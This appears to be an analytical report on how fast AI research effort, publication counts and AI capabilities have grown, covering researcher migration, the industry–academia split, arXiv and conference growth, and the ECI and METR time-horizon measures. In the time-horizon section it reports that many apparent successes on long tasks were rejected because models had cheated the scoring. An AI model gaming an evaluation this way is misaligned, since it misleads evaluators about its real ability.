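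The United States is gaining fewer AI researchers through migration. Stanford HAI reports that migration of AI talent to the country fell 89% between 2017 and 2025, with an 80% drop in the final year. Its chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), so some of the drop may come from people leaving. The net gain peaked at about 325 people a month in 2022 and fell to an average of 26 a month in 2025.

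At the 2022 peak, the United States was gaining only about 3,900 people a year, less than 2% of its present total. A fall in migration of this size can't change the number of American researchers much within a year or two. It could do more harm to frontier research if the people who move are much better than average, as companies' willingness to sponsor them suggests. The database doesn't cover China, so it may miss moves to and from one of the largest sources of AI talent.

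Conference attendance is a looser measure of the size of the field. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, had 26,380 attendees in 2025, about a quarter of the 101,120 across the major conferences that Stanford HAI tracks. These totals include people who watched online, who are hard to count, and someone who goes to three conferences is counted three times. Recruiters, students and investors also attend. Attendance shows that interest in the field is large but is a poor guide to how much research effort has grown.

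### Who makes the models and who writes the papers

Companies working alone made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 92%. Universities working alone made one, companies and universities together made five, and other kinds of organisation made the remaining two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the models between them.

No plausible revision of the list would close the gap of 87 to one, but the gap is partly a result of how Epoch AI chooses models. It adds a model for advancing the state of the art, for its historical importance or for being highly cited. A company's model can advance the state of the art on the day it is released, while citations take years to build up, so some university models from 2025 may join the list later. Universities also contributed to more models than the single one suggests. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the 2025 models and the University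 of Illinois to three, mostly through joint work.

The division of papers is almost the reverse, with academia writing 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%. Companies write a larger share in the countries that lead in AI models. In the United States, industry wrote about a quarter of the papers and universities about half.

Academic researchers also wrote most of the 100 most-cited papers in every year from 2021 to 2024. The number credited to industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies were spending more on research over those years, so the most likely explanation is that they now publish less of their best work. The industry count also understates companies' influence because it leaves out some joint papers. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, but Stanford HAI credits only six to industry as a whole, so at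 least one of Google's papers must have been a collaboration with another kind of institution.

### Why universities build so few leading models

Computing is the biggest obstacle for universities. At $2 per chip-hour, a $1 million research grant buys 500,000 chip-hours, enough to run 57 chips for a year. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Several universities might be able to pool their money for a training run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $22 million at that price. But final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If the universities needed as many experiments for each final run as OpenAI did, the whole project would cost about $220 million.

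Public programmes narrow the gap only a little. A year of the full NAIRR, the American scheme to give academics computing and data, would cost about $433 million. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about four days, at the rate Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives for the third quarter of 2026.

Pay also draws people to companies. OpenAI's British subsidiary gave its 110 employees £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares in its latest financial year, an average of £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million the year before. These figures cover all employees, not only researchers, and come from BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. An OpenAI advertisement for a safety researcher in May 2026 offered $295,000 to $445,000, according to Mint's *OpenAI will pay ₹3.7 crore to worry about a problem*. If the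 London accounts are typical, that salary may be less than half of the job's total pay once shares are included.

Universities can't match the shares that AI companies give their employees. IBTimes UK reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had $23.7 billion of share awards still to charge to its accounts. That averages more than $4 million for each person it employed three months later, though nobody outside the company knows how unevenly the awards are divided. Employees usually receive such shares in stages and lose the rest if they leave, so a researcher who wants to return to a university may have to give up a large amount of money.

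Rising pay also makes spending on staff a poor measure of growth in research effort. Some of the London increase may reflect a rise in OpenAI's share value, and some may come from hiring more senior people, which does add to research effort.

A professor who wants to study very large models can often do so only inside a company, which also pays more. Graduates face the same choice at the start of their careers. The loss of professors could eventually hurt the companies, because professors who leave universities stop training the students that companies would later hire. Academia's share of papers and of highly cited work doesn't yet show a decline in training, but it would be slow to reflect one. Papers from 2024 often report work that began a year or more earlier, and a shortage of teachers would take several more years to reduce the number of doctorates.

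### What universities still contribute

One view is that progress at the frontier no longer depends on universities. Companies build the most capable models and run most of the experiments at that scale. A technique that helps a small model may not help a large one, and academics usually can't afford to test it on a large one. They also can't easily build on the companies' latest work, because developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. On this view, a sudden halt to academic AI research would have little effect on the next generation of models.

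The opposing view gives more weight to what companies get from universities without paying for it. Nearly every researcher with a doctorate learned to do research at a university. Academics also write most of the papers that other researchers cite, and they built many of the tests that companies use to compare models, including MMLU. Low-budget research can also produce useful methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, trained a model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The comparison covers only some benchmarks, and Grok 4 is no longer a leading model, but a group without a giant data centre can make this kind of improvement in data.

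The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Companies can rely on the people and ideas they already have for a year or two, so the first view is probably right about the next few models. Over a decade, they need new researchers, and universities train most of them. It is harder to judge whether companies also need academic ideas, because citations mainly record what influences people who publish. If a company uses a method from a university paper without saying so, that influence doesn't appear in the citation data.

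How fast total research effort has grown depends on how it is divided between companies and universities. Suppose each supplies half of the effort that drives progress, and in a year company effort triples while university effort grows 5%. The total then only doubles. In the second year, at the same rates, the total grows 2.5-fold because companies now supply three-quarters of it, and over time its growth rate approaches that of company effort. If universities supplied only a tenth of the effort at the start, the total would grow 2.8-fold in the first year, and company figures alone would be a reasonable guide to overall growth.

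## How much more AI research is published, and what does the growth measure?

Measured growth in published AI research ranges from 6% a year for the broadest count of publications to more than 100% a year for submissions to one large conference. None of these series measures research effort well, because authors can submit the same paper several times, AI tools have made some kinds of paper much easier to write, and companies publish less of their best work than they used to.

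### Counting papers and patents

Stanford HAI counts AI publications using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. Software classifies each computer science paper as AI or not, using details such as its title and abstract. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts the papers that five leading conferences accepted. Submission figures for one of the five, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), come from the statistics website Paper Copilot and, for 2026, from ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

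| | First year | Last year | Average growth per year | Growth in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2013–2024 | 102,000 | 258,000 | 9% | 6% |
| AI patents granted, 2010–2024 | 3,866 | 131,121 | 29% | 8% |
| Papers accepted at five conferences, 2022–2025 | 8,733 | 19,800 | 31% | 38% |
| Submissions to ICML, 2022–2026 | 5,630 | 24,661 | 45% | 104% |

The OpenAlex series is the broadest but is slow to reflect new work. Journals published about twice as many of the 2024 papers as conferences did, and a journal can take a year or more to publish a paper. The series also includes only work in English.

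Preprints appear much sooner than peer-reviewed papers because authors post them online before review. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, where authors sort their papers into categories. According to Contaldi (2026), the artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, grew about 47% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, while the machine learning category, cs.LG, grew 18% a year. Authors can list a paper in several categories, so some of the growth in cs.AI probably comes from authors adding that label to work they would once have listed only under machine learning.

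Sources disagree even about how much a single category has grown. The Insider (2026) reports that cs.AI grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026, but by Contaldi's figures it roughly doubled over two years. The larger figure may count only papers whose authors chose cs.AI as their main category.

The five conferences added more papers each year after 2022 than before, but their growth rate hardly changed from the 29% a year of 2017 to 2022. Khanbayov and Kurban describe growth as accelerating after 2022, which is true only of the number of papers added each year. The subject matter changed much more. Papers with a language-model keyword rose from fewer than 340 a year up to 2022 to 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of the total.

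Submission counts overstate the amount of new research because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. ICML has accepted between 21% and 31% of submissions every year since 2017. If each submission had a one-in-four chance of acceptance and authors resubmitted until they succeeded, the average paper would be submitted four times. ICLR, another of the five conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. It rejected 8,408 after review, and authors withdrew another 5,042. Many of these papers may have gone to ICML, which received 12,554 more submissions in 2026 than in 2025.

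*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) explained that ICML 2026 also let researchers whose papers were accepted stay at home. This made submitting more attractive to people who couldn't travel. Preprints in cs.LG rose by only about 25% in the first nine months of 2026, so researchers probably didn't do twice as much machine-learning research that year.

At a steady acceptance rate, the number of accepted papers rises with submissions, even if the average submission gets worse. ICML accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives, so when submissions doubled in 2026, its accepted papers did too, from 3,260 to 6,552.

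A search error can also make growth look larger than it is. *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) initially reported 1,192 preprints in theoretical particle physics for December 2025, up 53% from 780 a year earlier. The search used the date of each paper's latest revision, so older papers dropped out of their original month when they were revised. By original submission date, the count rose 5%, from 815 to 855. Woit corrected the post after a reader pointed out the error.

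Patents are a weaker guide to frontier research than papers are. China accounted for 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, up from under 20% a decade earlier, so a large part of the growth in AI patents came from China. American patents made up 12% of the 2024 total but received 52% of the citations from later patents over 2010–2024. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, partly because inventors tend to cite patents from their own country. Many AI patents cover applications, such as a system that marks hazards on maps, rather than better models.

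### Two breaks in the growth of preprints

Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, looked for changes in the growth of preprints and then asked whether AI tools could explain them. The model of the monthly count has this form:

ln(papers) = starting level + growth rate × time + changes in growth rate + calendar effects + error

Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. The calendar effects account for seasonal patterns and the number of weekdays in a month. Contaldi fitted the model to data from January 2010 on and set two bends in advance, at April 2020 and April 2021, to account for a surge in papers during the pandemic and the decline that followed.

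Contaldi then searched for further bends by trying every month, without using AI model release dates. He compared the results using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra parameter. Lower scores are better, and by convention a drop of more than 10 is very strong evidence.

Submissions grew about 9% a year from 2010 to 2022. When Contaldi allowed one more bend in the trend, it fit best at the turn of 2022–23, close to ChatGPT's release, with growth of about 16% a year afterwards. With two more bends, the first moved back to mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the second fell between December 2025 and February 2026. Adding the second bend lowered the BIC by a further 41, or by 25 after correcting for correlated errors in neighbouring months.

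The two breaks came from different fields. In the table, "distance from trend" is how far submissions from December 2025 to September 2026 were above or below the 2022–2025 trend. The last two columns compare January–September totals with those of the year before.

| | Trend growth per year, 2022–2025 | Distance from trend | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cs.AI (artificial intelligence) | 47% | −5% | 41% | 43% |
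| cs.CL (language) | 44% | −21% | 21% | 19% |
| cs.LG (machine learning) | 18% | +6% | 20% | 25% |
| All computer science | 24% | +6% | 24% | 33% |
| Papers with no computer science listing | 8% | +17% | 10% | 28% |
| Mathematics | 7% | +27% | 6% | 44% |

Contaldi attributes the faster growth after 2022 entirely to computer science and AI research. The number of papers in other fields kept growing at about its historical rate, so early chatbots had no visible effect there.

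However, this doesn't show that computer science itself sped up in 2022, because Contaldi's counts by field begin only that January. Growth in the total number of papers can speed up even if each field grows at a constant rate. For example, if a quarter of all papers are in a field that grows 24% a year and the rest grow 8%, the total grows 12%. Once the faster field makes up half of all papers, as computer science now does, the total grows 16%. The steady growth at the five conferences since 2017 also suggests that AI research was expanding quickly well before 2022.

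The date of the first break is also uncertain. Submissions had dipped after the pandemic surge, and the dip ended in mid-2022. Contaldi therefore can't separate the first break from the recovery, which makes the break poor evidence that any particular event set off a boom in AI research.

The second break is clearer, but it does not appear in cs.AI or cs.CL. Papers in cs.AI kept growing at just over 40% a year, while growth in cs.CL had already slowed around early 2024. cs.LG shows weak signs of a break. Outside computer science, submissions jumped a few months after companies released models that could carry out long tasks with little supervision.

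Theorists and experimenters in particle physics make a useful comparison because they share conferences, funding and publishing habits. Growth in theory papers rose from 4% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. Contaldi concludes that the new tools helped most in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. The evidence is circumstantial, since an unrelated change in theoretical fields in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern.

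This may also explain the lack of a break in AI research output. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) classified 92% of 56,800 AI conference papers as empirical, and experiments take computing power and time even if a model writes the code and the text. Another possibility is that AI tools did raise output while the field's underlying growth was slowing, so the two effects cancelled out.

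Mathematics shows how far the number of papers can move away from the number of researchers. Contaldi split the growth exactly:

growth in papers = growth in authors × growth in papers per author ÷ growth in authors per paper

Between September 2025 and September 2026, monthly mathematics papers rose 2.08-fold, from 3,945 to 8,203. The number of different authors rose 1.64-fold, papers per author rose 1.14-fold, and authors per paper fell by a tenth. The number of trained mathematicians can't have grown by 64% in a year. Many more people must have posted a paper in that month, and a growing share of them worked alone.

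### Writing with AI

AI researchers were each publishing more papers long before the latest tools arrived. *Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of AI faculty nearly doubled in the decade to 2024, while papers per faculty member more than doubled to over 4.5 a year. Together these changes roughly quadrupled the number of papers. Students and collaborators do much of the work, so a professor with a larger group will have more papers without working any faster.

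Researchers disagree about how language models affect an individual scientist's output. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues reported that scientists posted 24–89% more preprints, depending on their field and background, after they began drafting with these models. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet challenged the result in 2026. As Contaldi describes the problem they found, the original study dated each scientist's adoption of AI to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts, and a detector is more likely to flag a scientist in a month when they post more papers.

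If the detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts that people wrote themselves, someone who posts one paper in a month has a 5% chance of a false alarm, while someone who posts four has a 19% chance (1 − 0.95^4). Recorded adoption dates will therefore tend to land in busy periods, and output can seem to rise even if AI had no effect. When the critics assigned false adoption dates by the same rule, they still found an increase.

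Contaldi's totals limit how large the effect could have been before late 2025, but a modest effect is still possible. If half the authors outside computer science had raised their output by 89%, submissions would have risen by about 45%, which would be obvious in the data. If a fifth had raised it by 24%, submissions would have risen by only 5% over three years, which is easy to miss.

Contaldi's own paper is an example of what has changed since. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours, over some 60 interactions with Contaldi. Contaldi estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a working week. One case can't establish an average, but papers produced this quickly aren't comparable with ones that took a week.

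Survey papers, which summarise other people's research, are especially easy to automate. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) found 10,063 computer science preprints from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in their titles. Growth sped up around 2022–2023. Scores from an AI-text detector also rose, though such detectors are unreliable.

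Lin and colleagues also compared ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic and found that pairs of surveys shared 60–70% of their references on average. This overlap suggests that the later surveys added little to the earlier ones. It doesn't prove that AI wrote them, because experts working separately would also cite many of the same papers.

### Pressure on peer review

Peer review depends on unpaid work by other researchers. ICLR 2026 needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four each. NeurIPS 2025 had 21,921 technical reviewers for 21,575 submissions. If submissions grow faster than the number of reviewers, reviewers have to do more work or papers get less attention.

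ICML's organisers now tie the supply of reviewers to the number of papers. Each submission must include the name of a qualified reviewer, and anyone who submits four or more papers must help run the conference, usually by reviewing. Reviewers who neglect the job can have their own papers rejected. These rules supply enough people, but they can't ensure that the extra reviewers are as careful or expert as the existing ones.

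Agarwal and colleagues are also trying to discourage "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. A researcher who splits one project into three papers triples the count without doing any more research. ICML 2026 required authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions, and its organisers could reject every paper by anyone who broke the rule.

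Some reviewers let AI write their reviews. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews at a major machine-learning conference in late 2025. ICLR ran two detectors on its reviews and alerted senior reviewers when both flagged a review as entirely machine-written. It also rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications, after at least three people had checked each case. NeurIPS (2026) went further in its position-paper track, which publishes arguments rather than new results. It required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for minor editing.

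Preprint servers have a similar problem, although their moderators check papers much less thoroughly. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap. Submissions reached 40,363 in September 2026, double the total two years earlier. The previous doubling took eight years. According to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), 150 to 300 volunteers moderate the site, which means an average of about 135 to 270 papers each in September.

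The limit has not reduced total submissions so far. They rose to 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026), even though October had the same number of weekdays as September. Contaldi had expected little effect. Only 23.5% of September's mathematics papers had an author who appeared on three or more papers that month, and the limit couldn't have stopped any of the others. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so co-authors can also take turns uploading to stay within the limit.

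Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told The Insider that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. That is compatible with Contaldi's finding, because a few people can create much of the moderators' work without causing most of the growth. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science entering the record depend on moderators' time rather than on how much science people are doing. If so, later arXiv counts will be even harder to interpret, though October's record shows no sign of this yet.

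### What companies keep to themselves

The number of papers at the five conferences grew 1.6-fold between 2023 and 2025. The electrical power available to OpenAI's data centres grew about 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. OpenAI used some of that power to serve customers, but a company can run many more experiments without having to publish any of them.

Industry's falling share of the most-cited papers suggests that companies publish less of their important work than they used to. They also share their code less often. Stanford HAI found that only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code, whereas in 2020 about as many models had open code as unreleased code. Developers offered 45 of the 2025 models through an online interface, which lets outsiders use a model without seeing how it works.

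Published research has also become more open over the same period. Coakley and colleagues found the share of empirical AI conference papers with shared code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. They estimate that the share other researchers could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate is rough because it relies on an earlier attempt to repeat 22 studies, only seven of which had shared both code and data.

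If the estimate is about right, the number of reproducible papers grew 24-fold in a decade while the total grew tenfold, so counting all papers understates the growth in research that others can build on. Both counts cover only published work, and a company can share the code for a minor paper while keeping its best training method secret.

Developers rarely disclose how they train frontier models, so it is hard to measure how much of this published research ends up in them. Some of it clearly does, such as Adam, a standard method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Adam began as a conference paper, and Chen and colleagues note that the paper later won an award for lasting influence. But acceptance is an unreliable sign of usefulness. Chen and colleagues also note that a conference rejected the paper on Mamba, a well-known alternative to the Transformer.

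Companies also influence what universities study. The surge in conference papers about language models came after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that many academics were studying a technology companies had already built. A paper that tests a company's model can expose a weakness for the developer to fix, but it may not improve the method for training the next model. Frontier companies can read everything universities publish but keep most of their own experiments private, so university researchers may spend time repeating them.

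## How fast have AI capabilities advanced since 2022?

The leading released models have improved quickly since 2022, and faster since about 2024, on the two best long-run measures. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has recently risen about 14 points a year, roughly twice its earlier pace. The length of the software tasks that the best models can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023. The evidence that progress has sped up comes mostly from programming and mathematics.

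### Why single benchmarks mislead

A benchmark can only compare models that get some of its questions right and others wrong. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, with the best models scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

Yearly gains on a benchmark shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the real pace of progress stays the same. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, models with ECI scores of 140, 145 and 150 should get 25%, 48% and 72% of the puzzles right, according to the curve in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If the curve continues, three more five-point gains would raise the result to about 88%, 95% and 98%. Each step is the same improvement in capability, but the first adds 23 percentage points and the last adds three, so someone who followed only ARC-AGI would think progress had nearly stopped.

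When scores are near zero, a benchmark can instead make progress look like a sudden acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though the second was much more capable. Scores can stay at zero through years of progress, then rise sharply once models start solving the problems.

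### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Researchers can get around saturation by linking benchmarks that have some tested models in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on test A, a newer model scores 88% on A and 50% on a harder test B, and the newest scores 88% on B. Researchers can compare the oldest and newest models through the middle one, even though those two were never tested on the same benchmark.

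Ho and colleagues used this formula to make the connection:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. If both tests have a slope of 0.2, going from 50% to 88% takes 10 points of capability, because 0.2 × 10 = 2 and 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. The newest model is therefore 20 points above the oldest.

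The benchmarks' slopes and difficulties aren't known in advance, so they also have to be estimated from the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. The capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time. That trend must come from the test results, because the method didn't assume it or use release dates or training compute.

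Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI revised the method in 2026. The original version found the single set of numbers that fitted best. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version that finds a range of plausible values for each number and the probability of each value. A model's published ECI is now the average of its range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The new version also allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others.

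Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the revision shifted scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Its main benefit is that Epoch AI can now estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

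A model's score can change as new test results arrive. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in September 2026 and 169 in November. At a pace of 14 points a year, that three-point change equals more than two months of progress, so small gaps between models don't mean much.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) bases METR's time horizon on a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

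To find out how long the tasks take, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, although the researchers had to estimate 21 of the lengths themselves. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

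Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h.

A model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is usually four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes has β = ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86, so it should succeed on about 23% of eight-hour tasks.

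A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

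### The trends since 2022

The table shows some of the leading models, with ECI intervals in brackets. The two models that fix the ECI scale have no interval.

| Release | Model | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 119 (104–122) | 36 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 (121–130) | 5 minutes |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 19 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 (141–144) | 39 minutes |
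| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 (153–157) | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | no reliable figure |

The figures come from several rounds of measurement, so small differences between rows may not be real. METR also had to use a later version of GPT-3.5 in place of the original. But the overall gains are far larger than the errors these problems could cause. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 24 points higher. Claude Fable 5.2 came out only 15 months after GPT-5 and scored another 24 points higher.

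Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate had little effect on the trend.

More recent estimates show faster growth. In January, METR (2026) published results from a larger set of tasks, which gave a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. By October, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

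The time horizon is also saturating. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because few of its tasks are hard enough for the newest models. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, often because the model had cheated the scoring. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up again in late 2026.

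The ECI can show whether progress is speeding up, but so far it gives only a hint that it is. Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026 with 162.5 points. At 14 points a year, the record should have reached about 168 by November, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Recalculation may account for some of the difference, since it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by three points. Bogaart and colleagues also find that the new score is above the earlier trend, but caution that it is only one data point.

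### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In late 2025, Epoch AI found that two straight lines with a bend in April 2024 fitted the record ECI score since December 2021 better than a single line. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 afterwards.

The analysis used only 17 record-setting models, so the uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Adding the bend lowered the Bayesian information criterion, the score that Contaldi used for preprints, by only 3.4 points, when a drop of 10 would be very strong evidence. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, two lines scored better than one on this criterion about 80% of the time.

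Using largely the same data as Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold speed-up starting in the same month. When they ran their method on artificial data with no speed-up, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. Their result therefore adds little to Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024. METR uses different tests, but its data are not fully independent support, because the two measures cover many of the same models and both depend heavily on programming. If developers simply started to train harder for programming tests, both measures would speed up. The size of the change also depends on the tasks METR uses. With its original tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

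Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checking how well they predicted the later part. A curve that bends just to fit noise should predict badly. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On the fourth, an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, a single straight line predicted best.

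Taken together, the results make a speed-up in programming and mathematics very likely, but its size is uncertain.

### Do reasoning models explain the change?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with six for other models. In the April 2026 analysis, separate trend lines for the two groups gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

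The timing doesn't fit perfectly, since Epoch AI's earlier estimate puts the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The method may explain the mismatch, because it required the two lines to meet and so couldn't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused both a jump and a steeper slope, the best fit would place the bend somewhat before the jump.

However, progress may also have sped up among models without reasoning. Their record score rose by about four points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by almost eight in the eight months to GPT-4.5. This suggests that reasoning wasn't the only cause of the speedup, but the evidence is weak because GPT-4's score is uncertain.

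Reasoning models arrived while developers were also using more inference compute and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from an automatic score. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of reasoning itself. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and the speed-up appears in these fields. The WeirdML benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. That could explain why it shows no speed-up, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect anyway.

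Another weakness of the comparison is that Epoch AI's series of record-setting models without reasoning ends in February 2025, and companies have probably put their best work into reasoning models since then. The six-point trend therefore doesn't show how fast models would have improved without reasoning.

### How forecasts compared with results

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

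Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. In a survey about 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated the results on two other benchmarks. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and models reached 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

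The ECI allows a similar check on simple extrapolation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best models were improving by about 13 ECI points a year. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate gives a score of about 166 in November 2026, or 170 at the top of their confidence interval, but the actual record was 174.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold came closer. In March 2026, those betting on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave 170–175 the highest probability of any range, at 29%. The record was then under 160, so they already expected progress to be at least as fast as the recent trend.

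Test scores came out higher than most forecasters expected. Because they were predicting plain scores, their underestimates make it less likely that the acceleration is just a result of how researchers fitted their curves. This doesn't prove that progress sped up, because people can also underestimate a steady trend. It also doesn't rule out that the tests have become a worse guide to ability.

### What the scores leave out

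Neither measure has a natural unit. Epoch AI says that only relative changes in the slope of the ECI are meaningful, because the scale is arbitrary. Even these depend on the formula, which counts a rise from 140 to 150 as the same progress as a rise from 100 to 110, and nobody can check this against an independent measure of intelligence.

A model's time horizon in hours depends on whose working times are used to measure it. When METR's contractors fixed problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A model with a two-hour horizon by the contractors' times might have a horizon of 7 to 24 minutes by the maintainers'. The doubling time would be the same, as long as the ratio between the two groups' times didn't change with the length of the task.

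The choice of tasks can also change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. For models from 2024, they got 143 days on their own tasks.

Whether progress is speeding up also depends on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 130 days, which is very close to METR's latest figure. This growth is a straight line on the ECI but a curve that gets steeper when measured in hours, because doubling from one hour adds one hour and doubling from eight adds eight.

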